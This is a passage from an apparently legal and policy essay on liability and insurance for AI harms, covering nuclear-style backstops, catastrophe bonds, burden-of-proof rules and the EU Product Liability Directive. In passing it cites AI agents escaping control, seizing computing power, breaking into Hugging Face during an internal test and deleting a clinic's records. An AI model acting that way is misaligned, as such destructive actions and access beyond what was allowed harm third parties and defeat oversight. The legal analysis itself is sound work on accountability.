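CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop for AI, like the nuclear scheme's, but to hold it in reserve until there is enough data on losses to design it properly. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that if they are right, the backstop will cost nothing because the government will never have to pay. But even without a payout, a developer that expects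 taxpayers to cover its worst disaster has less reason to prevent it, and society bears that extra risk.

A backstop can leave the developer liable for some losses. American space launch companies insure against the largest loss the government considers probable, up to $500 million. The government may then pay the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since 1988, but the company is liable again for anything beyond that. This gives a rich company a reason to avoid the very worst accidents, but gives little incentive to a company that would already be bankrupt.

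The American oil spill fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout considers this the worst design for safety, because a company pays the same tax however well it maintains its tankers. He thinks such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. His criticism is a little harsh on the oil fund, which can recover money from whoever caused a spill. But a similar tax on AI computing power would, on its own, only compensate victims.

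### How far the nuclear comparison holds

A government can create insurance where none exists, as happened with nuclear power. Nuclear cover is now cheap, with the average site paying about 0.3 percent of its limit each year. Insurers quoted Trout prices at least twenty times as high for AI. Insurers have had more than sixty years to study reactors, and most American reactors are large plants of a few similar types that change slowly. An AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, so an insurer's study of one model could be out of date before the policy expires.

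New reactor designs are already causing difficulties for the nuclear scheme. Rispoli (2026), in *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, explains that regulators wrote the scheme's requirements for large, traditional reactors and may have to judge smaller or unusual designs differently. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would count as one reactor and owe up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere. A plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing, because the charges apply only from 100 megawatts, and it would need at most $74 million of private cover. If a few new designs can cause this much difficulty, an AI scheme with fixed thresholds for computing power would need frequent revision.

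Nuclear owners also cooperate more easily because many are local utilities that do not compete for the same customers. A reactor stays in one place, but a thief can copy a model's weights, and a foreign developer can offer a dangerous model without joining an American pool.

The liability cap is the part of the scheme least worth copying for AI. Critics call it a subsidy because owners do not have to insure against the worst accidents or pay for them. Supporters answer that victims get a guaranteed source of money, probably faster than through ordinary lawsuits. Both points are correct, but the size of the cap matters. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

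Trout thinks a high enough liability cap would do little harm, since a company that already fears a huge loss will not take much more care to avoid an even larger one. This is plausible for a developer whose assets are smaller than the cap, because it could not pay more anyway. But a $16 billion cap would save a developer with $200 billion up to $84 billion in a $100 billion disaster, so the largest subsidy would go to the companies best able to pay. A government can set up a pool and make developers strictly liable without any cap. If it does grant a cap, it should at least demand a great deal in return.

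### Losses that no pool could pay

Some disasters would cost more than all the developers together own. Proposals for covering these losses would either use money from outside the industry or charge developers for the risk while they can still pay.

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to raise money from investors for hurricane and earthquake losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how an AI developer could do the same. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a high yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. One advantage is that the money would be set aside before any disaster happened.

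The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent a year and would want an extra return of four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the bonds' value each year. Five developers each spending $10 million a year could support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Those bonds would cover at most 2.5 percent of a $20 billion loss, though the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, according to AI Frontiers.

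The event that triggers payment is difficult to define. A court judgment would be an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system seizing a certain amount of computing power, would be quick but might not match the harm. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about blame but weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Investors might also want even higher returns than the proposal assumes, because a serious AI disaster would probably make their technology shares fall at the same time.

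To reward safety, the developer's payments on a catastrophe bond would rise and fall with an independent risk index. This would require auditors to compare developers reliably, which they cannot yet do. Developers would also have an incentive to seek generous scores, as bond issuers did with credit ratings. For now, catastrophe bonds look like a useful supplement to a pool for medium-sized disasters.

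Under Weil's proposal, courts would award punitive damages against a developer after a near miss. Suppose an escaped agent does $20 million of damage, and the court finds that the same failure had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court would add the expected cost, $100 million, to the award. A developer that foresaw such awards would have a reason to prevent the failure, even though it could never pay $1 trillion.

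Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections:

- No court has used punitive damages this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process.
- Small accidents that signal an uninsurable risk may be hard to find.
- Courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without much of the relevant information.
- Developers would get such an unclear signal that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers.

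The break-in at Hugging Face makes the second objection less convincing, since it was a fairly small accident with an obvious connection to larger ones. The other objections are serious. If the court in the example had put the chance at 1 in 1,000, the extra award would have been $1 billion, and no evidence could show which estimate of the chance was right. That award would also have been fifty times the actual damage, although the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Legislation could solve part of the problem by setting a scale of penalties for defined near misses.

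Trout would instead charge developers before anything goes wrong. The government would promise to cover uninsurable losses, and every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run. With the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $100 million.

To estimate the chances, the government would survey experts every year, including the developers' own. Using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, it would ask experts for their own answers and for predictions of what others will answer, then pay them more if their answer proved more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to be honest. Developers would still want to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay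 for safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers supported.

The survey would be a good way to collect private opinions, but honest experts can share the same mistake, and there is no record of catastrophes to check their opinions against. The fee may also fail to reward safety. Trout criticises the government's old charges for nuclear indemnity because they depended only on a reactor's power, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. He recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. That fee would have much the same fault unless it also fell when a developer improved its safeguards.

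Trout concedes that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. For that risk, his programme is in effect a tax on dangerous training. The tax could still discourage some of that training, and developers would owe it without anyone having to prove in court that they had caused harm.

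## Shifting the burden of proof when a developer withholds evidence

Most ways of making developers pay, including liability insurance, work only if a victim can show what went wrong. Trout's training fee is an exception. Courts and legislatures have several ways to stop a firm from winning merely because it withheld the evidence.

### Rules for missing proof

The burden of proof consists of two duties. The duty to produce evidence requires a party to put forward enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The duty to persuade determines who loses if the court is still undecided after hearing all the evidence. The claimant usually has both, but a law can shift one without the other. If a developer only has to produce evidence, some credible test results may be enough, and the claimant still has to persuade the court. If the developer has to persuade, it loses whenever those results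 leave the court undecided. In American federal courts, an ordinary presumption shifts only the duty to produce evidence unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's patient records and the clinic sues the agent's developer. The table shows how each rule would change the case.

| Rule | Effect on the case | How the developer can still win |
|---|---|---|
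| Shifted duty to produce evidence | The developer must put forward evidence about its safeguards or lose on that point | Produce credible evidence, after which the clinic must still persuade the court |
| Shifted duty to persuade | The developer must convince the court that its safeguards were reasonable | Show that they probably were |
| Adverse inference | The court may conclude that logs the developer destroyed would have hurt its case | Explain the loss, or win on other evidence |
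| Rebuttable presumption | Once the clinic proves certain basic facts, the court takes another fact as true: that the agent was defective, that the developer was careless, or that the agent caused the loss | Disprove the presumed fact, or dispute the basic ones |
| Strict liability | The clinic does not have to prove carelessness at all | Show that the agent did not cause the loss or, in most product cases, that it had no defect |

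California law presumes that a person who breaks a safety law was careless. The Supreme Court of California explained in a case about a truck's failed brakes that the presumption applies when the law was meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred and protect the kind of person who was hurt. The defendant can rebut it by proving it acted as a sensible person trying to obey the law would have, so a developer with good records could win. Under strict liability those records would not help the developer, but a clinic that could not show what the agent did might still lose on causation.

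### Hunters, a swimming pool and a drug

The best-known American case on shifting the burden is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with two other men when both fired at a bird in his direction. One pellet hit his eye and another his lip, and nobody could tell whose gun they came from. Under the ordinary rule, Summers might have lost against both men, because neither was more likely than the other to have hit his eye. The court held that because both had been careless, each was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he had not caused it.

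The court in *Summers* remarked that defendants are ordinarily in a far better position to show which of them caused an injury, but nothing suggested that these two defendants were. It shifted the burden because both had been careless, though neither was hiding anything. This limits how much the case can help victims of AI. If agents from two developers had both broken into the clinic's network, the clinic could rely on *Summers* only after proving that both developers were careless, which is often the hardest part.

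*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is closer to the problem of missing logs. A man and his five-year-old son drowned in a motel pool with nobody watching. The motel had not provided a lifeguard, who would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. The family showed that the motel was careless and that a competent lifeguard would very probably have saved the father and son. The Supreme Court of California then put the burden on the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. Otherwise, it reasoned, a pool owner could break the safety rules and benefit from the resulting lack of witnesses.

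A court could treat a developer that broke a logging law in the same way. But the motel's failure also made drowning more likely, whereas a missing log may only make the cause of an accident harder to find. A court should therefore want some other reason to think the developer's system caused the damage.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California went further, in a case where neither side had the evidence. Doctors had given pregnant women the drug DES to prevent miscarriage, and it could cause cancer in their daughters ten or more years later. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it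 could not have made her mother's pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

Three dissenting judges argued that the companies could no more disprove causation than the claimants could prove it, so shifting the burden guaranteed that the claimants would win on that point. The majority replied that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. That reasoning holds only if the products are equally dangerous. It might suit identical copies of a freely available model that many companies run, but not different models from several developers. The dissenters were right that shifting the burden produces evidence only if the defendant has some.

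### When electronic evidence disappears

American federal courts are more cautious about evidence that a party has lost. Since December 2015 they have followed Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure for electronic information. An article in the journal Judicature, *Rule 37(e)* (2015), explains the questions a judge has to ask:

1. Should the party have kept the information? The duty normally begins when a lawsuit is under way or reasonably foreseeable.
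2. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it?
3. Is the information gone for good, with no way to restore or replace it?
4. Did the loss damage the other side's case? If so, the judge may do what is necessary to repair the damage, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information? Only then may the judge presume that it was unfavourable, let the jury presume so, or decide the whole case against the party.

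Some federal courts used to allow an adverse inference against a party that had lost evidence merely through negligence. According to the National Law Review, the committee behind the 2015 rule deliberately ended this for electronic information. That makes sense, because someone who loses files by accident may lose files that would have helped their case as well as ones that would have hurt it.

Rule 37(e) gives little help to victims when a developer routinely deletes its logs. If a developer erases its agents' logs after 30 days and has no reason to expect a lawsuit, it normally faces no penalty under the rule, even if the victim discovers the damage on day 31. The rule also does not cover logs that the developer never kept.

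### The argument for penalising silence

The case for going further than Rule 37(e) has four premises:

1. The developer holds the evidence and can produce it cheaply.
2. The victim cannot get it any other way.
3. Silence is informative, because a developer with good evidence would show it.
4. A penalty for silence will therefore bring disclosure.

As the Hugging Face break-in showed, the developer usually holds the evidence. Copying its records is cheap, but reviewing them may not be, and disclosure can also hurt the developer's business if it reveals trade secrets.

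Victims may be able to get the evidence another way, depending on the country and the stage of the case. American courts let claimants demand documents from the other side, but usually only after they have set out a plausible case, which may be impossible without the documents. Even a state with subpoena power can struggle to get evidence, if California's allegations about OpenAI are right.

The claim that silence is informative comes from an economic theory called unravelling. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces it to a 1981 paper by Paul Milgrom. Suppose several developers have safety scores from 1 to 10, and each can publish its score or stay silent. The developer with a 10 publishes. Customers then know that a silent developer has at most a 9, so the developer with a 9 publishes too, and so on until only the developer with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing.

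The theory assumes that disclosure is cheap and that customers can check it, know each developer has a score, and draw the right conclusion from silence. People often fail to draw that conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which one player could disclose information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Jurors usually decide one case and never learn whether they were right, so they might make the same mistake. This is a reason to write the inference from silence into law, although a laboratory game is only indirect evidence about trials.

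### What a penalty for silence reveals

In an invented example of the penalty, a victim sues a developer for 100, and the developer can stay silent or spend 5 to disclose all its records. If it discloses, a careful developer loses with probability 0.1 and a careless one with probability 0.9. If it stays silent, it loses with probability 0.1, because the victim lacks the records. The penalty raises that last probability to 0.8.

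| Developer | Expected cost of silence, no penalty | Expected cost of silence, with penalty | Expected cost of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 |
| Careless | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95 |

Without the penalty, both developers stay silent, because silence costs each of them 10, while disclosure would cost the careful developer 15 and the careless one 95. No one can then tell from their silence which developer was careful. With the penalty, the careful developer discloses and pays 15 on average, while the careless one stays silent and pays 80. Silence is now evidence of carelessness, but only because the penalty gave the careful developer a reason to disclose. The third premise therefore depends on the penalty being large enough.

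In this example, the penalty raises the share of cases that victims of the careless developer win from one in ten to eight in ten. A developer used to expect to pay the same for a claim whether or not it was careful, but now being careful saves it 65. The careful developer pays 5 more than before, which is the cost of disclosing.

But the careless developer's records, which would do the most to help others avoid the same accident, stay hidden. To get them, the court would have to make a silent developer lose with a probability above 0.95. If the records would also expose the developer to other lawsuits costing it 10, however, disclosure would cost it 105, and it would rather lose this case for certain. Getting the records would then require a court order backed by heavy fines, or an inspector with a right to see them.

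The example also assumes that a developer discloses everything. A careless developer might look careful if it could choose which tests to show. The law would therefore have to specify which records count as full disclosure.

### Developers that never ran the test

Penalising developers for withholding evidence gives them a reason not to collect it. Suppose a developer has not tested its model for a particular danger, and thinks the results are equally likely to make it look careful or careless. If it runs the test, it expects to pay either 15 or 80, an average of 47.5. If it doesn't, and the court penalises only developers that withhold existing evidence, it expects to pay 10. Without the penalty, it would pay 10 either way. With the penalty, not testing saves it 37.5 on average, plus the cost of the test.

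Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found a similar effect in a more general model. Firms that must disclose everything they know about a product's risks gather less information, because they can't withhold bad results. The same happens if firms are liable for negligence. Under strict liability the effect disappears, because firms no longer care whether they reveal the risks.

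The remedy is to penalise developers for not testing as well. If a developer that never tested also lost with probability 0.8, its expected loss would be 80 without a test and 47.5 with one, before counting the cost of the test. It would therefore run any test that cost less than 32.5, and might also find the fault in time to fix it.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner proposed a rule of this kind for chemicals. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that American law rewarded manufacturers for ignorance. People who blamed a product for their cancer had to produce research linking the two, and a manufacturer that did such research risked producing evidence against itself. She reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce.

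Wagner separates uncertainty that a firm could have prevented by testing from uncertainty that science cannot yet resolve. For example, showing with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents, which nobody is going to feed. Her proposal deals mainly with the preventable kind:

- The court presumes that a product caused the victim's harm if the manufacturer did not do minimal testing, the victim had normal or foreseeable contact with the product, and the harm is serious and could plausibly have come from it.
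- The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, even with tests done after the lawsuit began.
- If the manufacturer did the minimal tests, the victim has to prove causation in the usual way.
- If it did comprehensive tests and found the product safe, it is immune from such suits.
- Manufacturers get five to ten years' notice, and the law might cap damages.

Most of Wagner's proposal for chemicals would suit AI. A developer can test in weeks whether a model gives dangerous medical advice to a distressed user. A panel of experts could set the minimum tests, as Wagner suggests, and update them more often than for chemicals. But the immunity would be a mistake, because tests of AI models are better at finding dangers than at proving safety. A developer that had tested thoroughly should regain the ordinary burden of proof, but not receive immunity.

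Frontier developers already test their models a great deal, so their ignorance is likely to have causes other than a lack of testing. A company can avoid asking an awkward question, such as how months of conversation with a chatbot affect lonely teenagers. It can also fail to combine what its teams separately know, as OpenAI did before the break-in, though there is no sign that this was deliberate. A list of minimum tests would not catch either problem. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, therefore argues that the law should make large companies investigate what they deliberately do not know. She builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", under which a court would make a defendant pay for the missing research.

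Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* objects that Lahav ignores existing testing rules, especially for medicines, and that a single study of a disease rarely proves what caused it. The second point is less of a problem for AI if the developer has kept the model, because an expert can then run it on the same request a thousand times in a day.

*Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes treating the failure to test as a public nuisance in itself, so that a court could order testing before anyone had proved an injury. This would help when the potential harm is too serious to wait for that proof. But judges would have to decide which of many possible tests a developer should have run, and an expert agency is better suited to that job. Governments can go further and require proof of safety before sale, as the EU did for chemicals.

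### Logs that nobody kept

Courts have occasionally helped victims when a firm failed to keep records. Wagner describes a Missouri case, *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), in which a chemical plant had released toxic substances for years without recording what or how much, despite environmental rules on monitoring and reporting. The court excused large gaps in the victims' proof of causation because the company's conduct had made it impossible. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* reports that California courts have also shifted the burden of proof because of poor records, including in a 2008 dispute over a local living-wage law.

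People harmed by AI should not have to rely on a sympathetic judge. A law could require developers to keep, for a fixed period, the model version, its instructions, a log of its agents' actions and the reasons for any decision to weaken a safeguard. If one of these records were missing, the court could make a presumption against the developer about what it would have shown. A missing action log, for example, could support a presumption about what the agent did, but not about how well the developer had tested it.

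Keeping every record forever would be a bad idea because conversation logs contain private information about users. A reasonable law might require developers to keep records of agents' actions and test results for several years, but ordinary chats for a much shorter period unless someone reported harm.

### Models nobody can explain

A developer may hand over all its evidence and still be unable to explain why its model acted as it did, but victims often don't need that explanation. The clinic needs to show that the agent deleted its records and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented this. Logs and tests may be enough to show both.

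The same is true of some discrimination claims. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, propose comparing an algorithm's decisions with the human decisions it replaced, which does not require anyone to see inside the algorithm. Suppose being a woman lowered an applicant's chance of a loan by 5 percentage points when bank staff decided, and lowers it by 12 points now that a model decides, so the model has added 7 points. The method needs good data on both periods, and it would not excuse the bank for the first 5 points.

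When the missing explanation matters, a presumption has the fault that the dissenters saw in *Sindell*. If no developer can meet the burden, careful and careless developers both lose, and the rule produces no evidence and is in effect strict liability. A legislature may have good reasons to want strict liability for dangerous models, but it should adopt it openly so that developers and insurers know what they are liable for.

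### Secrets and speculative claims

A careful developer may have good reasons to stay silent. In the example, it discloses only if disclosure costs less than 70. Suppose its records also contained a training method that would cost it 70 to reveal. Disclosure would then cost 75 instead of 5. The developer would expect to pay 85 if it disclosed and 80 if it didn't, so it would stay silent and look careless.

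Confidential review reduces the cost of disclosure. A judge can read the records in private, limit access to the other side's lawyers and experts, or appoint a neutral expert. If this cut the cost from 75 to 15, the careful developer would expect to pay 25 and would disclose. Silence would also become better evidence of carelessness, because fewer developers would have an innocent reason for it. However, the public would learn less, and courts would compete with auditors for the same few experts.

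A penalty for silence could also attract weak claims. A developer with no records would expect to lose 80 on any claim that triggered the penalty, so it would rather settle for 70 than go to trial, even if its system had nothing to do with the harm. Claimants should therefore have to meet a plausibility threshold by showing that they came into contact with the system, that they suffered a real loss, and that a system of this kind could have caused it. Someone who was refused a loan should at least show that the lender probably used the model.

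The threshold should be lower for ordering disclosure than for presuming fault or causation, because in the example a mistaken order costs a careful developer 5, while a mistaken presumption can cost it most of the 100. A court could first order the developer to hand over its records in confidence, and presume facts against it only if it refused or had broken a duty to keep them. The EU's new product liability rules also combine disclosure with presumptions.

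### Blameless developers and useful products

The main objection to presumptions is that some developers who lose under them did nothing wrong. In the example, a careful startup that lost its logs in a server failure would expect to pay 80 per claim, as much as a careless one. If its product earned 50 for every claim brought against it, the startup would stop selling it, although the product was worth selling when a claim cost 10.

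One reply is that someone blameless loses whichever side bears the burden of proof. If the court cannot find out what happened and the developer wins, an innocent victim bears the loss. The developer could usually have prevented the uncertainty by keeping records, but the victim could do nothing. With records, the startup would expect to pay 15 and could keep selling. This reply is convincing if the duty to keep records was clear in advance and affordable. It fails if a court invents the duty afterwards, or if the evidence was impossible to get. A developer whose logs disappeared despite reasonable precautions should be able to say so and have the ordinary burden of proof apply.

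In the example, the careful developer discloses and the careless one stays silent as long as the penalty for silence sets the chance of losing between 0.15 and 0.95. Lowering that chance from 0.8 to 0.3 would reduce what a blameless developer without records expects to pay from 80 to 30. But it would also reduce what a developer saves by being careful and keeping records, from 65 to 15 on each claim. While courts can't tell unlucky developers from careless ones, a legislature can't reduce the penalty for one group without reducing it for the other.

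Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, accepts that the opacity of AI may make carelessness hard to prove, but warns that strict liability could still leave the people it protects worse off. Many victims already have health insurance that pays for their injuries. If developers must insure against the same injuries, they pass the cost on in higher prices, and customers pay twice for overlapping cover. If strict liability prevented $20 of harm per customer but added $30 to insurance costs, each customer would be $10 worse off.

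The same argument applies to a presumption that developers can almost never rebut. The argument is much weaker when developers can rebut the presumption with ordinary records, because careful developers then avoid most of the extra liability. It is also weaker for bystanders such as Hugging Face, who can be harmed by a developer's tests without buying the product whose price would rise.

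## The European rules on disclosure and presumed defects

From 9 December 2026, European law will combine strict liability with presumptions that a company can rebut. If a company refuses a court order to hand over evidence about its product, the court will presume that the product was defective. This rule comes from *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. A directive is an EU law that sets goals the 27 member states must achieve through their own laws. This one replaces a 1985 directive that already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Under the 1985 directive, victims still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and they got no help in obtaining the manufacturer's records.

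### Software as a product

Januschewsky (2026) writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product. The new directive settles this by naming software in its definition of a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, it makes no difference whether customers install the software or use it through the cloud, and courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer (European Parliament and Council, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

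Information still does not count as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction, but the court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI developer might argue that a chatbot's answer is also only information. That argument looks weak for software sold to give medical advice, because giving safe advice is its function, but stronger for a general chatbot that a user asks for medical advice.

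A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse and any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The recitals also state that listing every conceivable side effect does not make an unsafe product safe. Manufacturers remain responsible for as long as they can send updates. They can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, or that the product was defective because it lacked an update it needed to stay safe.

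### One patient's claim

Suppose a German company launches an AI triage tool in March 2027. Patients describe their symptoms on a clinic's website, and the tool tells them how soon to see a doctor. Lena reports a fever, a stiff neck and a rash that does not fade when pressed. The tool tells her to rest and book an appointment for the next day. She has bacterial meningitis, reaches hospital twelve hours later and loses most of her hearing. She sues the company in a German court.

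Lena proves her injury with medical records, then asks for the company's test records. Under Article 9, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She has a transcript of the conversation and a statement from an emergency doctor that her symptoms called for an ambulance. That should be enough, although the directive does not define plausibility, so courts will have to. (Commentary from before 2024 often calls the disclosure rule Article 8, its number in the original proposal.)

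The court can order only what is necessary and proportionate. Lena might get the tests on meningitis symptoms, complaints about other missed emergencies and the tool's change history, but probably not every document about its design. If the evidence is scattered across databases, the court can make the company compile it into something she can understand. The company can ask for evidence too, such as phone records that show when she read the advice.

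Lena has to start her lawsuit before she can use this rule, because the directive leaves disclosure before trial to national law. In Germany, the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so she takes a financial risk before she knows what the records contain.

The company objects that disclosing its tests would show competitors how it tunes the model. Secrecy does not automatically excuse it from disclosure, but the court must weigh the company's interest against Lena's. The court could let only a few people read the documents, close part of the hearing or accept redacted copies. Redaction would need careful supervision, since the company's most sensitive results may also show how the tool fails.

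The company still refuses, so under Article 10 the court must presume that the tool was defective. The directive leaves any further sanction, such as a fine, to national law.

Causation is less certain. The court must presume it where Lena has "established" that the product is defective and her injury is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. The article does not specify whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. Because of the company's refusal, nobody knows exactly what the defect was, so the court would struggle to decide what injuries it would typically cause. A sensible court would probably accept the defect Lena alleged, a tendency to underrate emergencies, and find that late treatment is its typical result. But she would be wise to have a specialist testify that treatment twelve hours earlier would probably have saved her hearing.

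The company can rebut either presumption. Suppose its expert testifies that meningitis sometimes destroys hearing within hours, which leaves the court unsure whether faster treatment would have helped. The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal must be. German law normally requires the party rebutting a legal presumption to prove the opposite, so doubt is not enough and Lena wins. The court awards her medical costs, lost income and whatever German law allows for pain and suffering. The company's terms of use cannot reduce the award, and no national law may cap it.

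| Stage of Lena's claim | 2024 directive | 1985 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rules cover the tool | They cover software, including cloud services | Disputed, so the company could have contested this first |
| Damage | Lena proves it | Lena proves it |
| Test records | The company must disclose them once her claim is plausible | National procedure decides |
| Defect | After the refusal, the company must disprove it | Lena proves it |
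| Causation | If her injury is typical of the defect, the company must disprove it | Lena proves it, though a court may draw inferences from the circumstances |

The largest change for German claimants may be their access to records. Mondaq's *New Product Liability Directive* notes that German civil procedure has generally had no disclosure duty on this scale.

If the triage company had built its tool on a frontier developer's model, and the defect lay in that model, Lena could sue the developer as well. Each would be liable to her for the whole amount. If the developer were outside the EU, she could also sue any importer or authorised representative it had.

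### Claims against a company that discloses

If the company obeys the order, Lena does not get the presumption that a refusal would have triggered, but she can still get one in three other ways.

The first is to show that the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a logging function required by law, so a developer can't benefit from leaving the logs out. This route works only if the rule already applies to the company. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, but the EU has delayed a core part of that Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Lena might have more success with the older rules on medical devices.

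The second is an obvious malfunction during ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An AI agent that deleted a family's photographs when asked to sort them would probably qualify. The advice to Lena was probably not an obvious malfunction, because doctors also miss meningitis, and a court would need expert evidence to tell a malfunction from an understandable mistake.

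The third applies when proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure. Suppose the records show that the tool recognised 97 percent of emergencies in testing, and no one can explain why it missed Lena's. If proving a defect, causation or both would be excessively difficult, the court must presume whichever of them Lena shows to be likely. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof hard. Her expert might enter her message 200 times and find that the tool misses the emergency 70 times, which would make a defect look likely.

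How much this helps claimants depends on the country. German judges normally have to be nearly certain of a fact, so a claimant there gains a lot from only having to show that it is likely. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so an Irish claimant might gain little. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive generally forbids member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so courts may have to decide whether that wording is lawful.

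None of these presumptions sets how safe a triage tool has to be, so the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the tool was defective. If nurses on a telephone line recognise 95 percent of emergencies, the company could argue that its tool, which recognises 97 percent, is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. Lena could answer that her symptoms are a textbook warning sign that a tool should never miss.

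### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A company that cannot rebut the presumptions may still have a defence. The most important for AI is the development risk defence, which frees a company from liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, and for software the relevant period includes the time when the company could still update it.

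A developer therefore gains nothing by not knowing about a fault that an available test would have revealed. This avoids the problem Wagner found in American chemicals law, which rewarded companies for not testing. Researchers have also known for years that language models invent facts and can behave unpredictably, so a developer could hardly argue that such failures are undiscoverable in general. The defence might still succeed for a specific fault, such as a hidden behaviour that no existing technique could have exposed. The victim would then bear the loss from the kind of danger that developers themselves do not understand.

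Member states may, in some circumstances, remove the defence that a fault was undiscoverable. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. A person harmed by such a fault could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

### Losses and products outside the rules

Only human beings can claim for their own losses under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for work at all. Januschewsky notes that the directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage. If an AI agent deleted a clinic's patient records, the clinic could not use these rules, because it is an organisation and the records are used for work.

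Under the directive, losing money does not by itself give anyone a claim, nor does a breach of privacy or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent, with the directive, which makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. If an agent sent a customer's savings to a fraudster, the directive would therefore usually not apply, and the customer would have to rely on a contract or national law.

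These rules would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face either. The victim was a company, and OpenAI's agents were part of an internal test, while the directive covers products placed on the EU market or put into service there.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a small model is therefore not liable for its defects, but a company that builds the model into a product is. Software supplied in exchange for money or, in most cases, personal data counts as commercial. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its other services. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a business's website would not be exempt, because the business context matters more than the price. That seems the better reading, since the directive elsewhere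 treats products as commercial even when companies give them away.

Victims normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation ends ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The directive does not require companies to carry insurance. If the triage company went bankrupt, Lena might get nothing unless her country had a compensation scheme, which is optional under the directive.

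### When and where the rules apply

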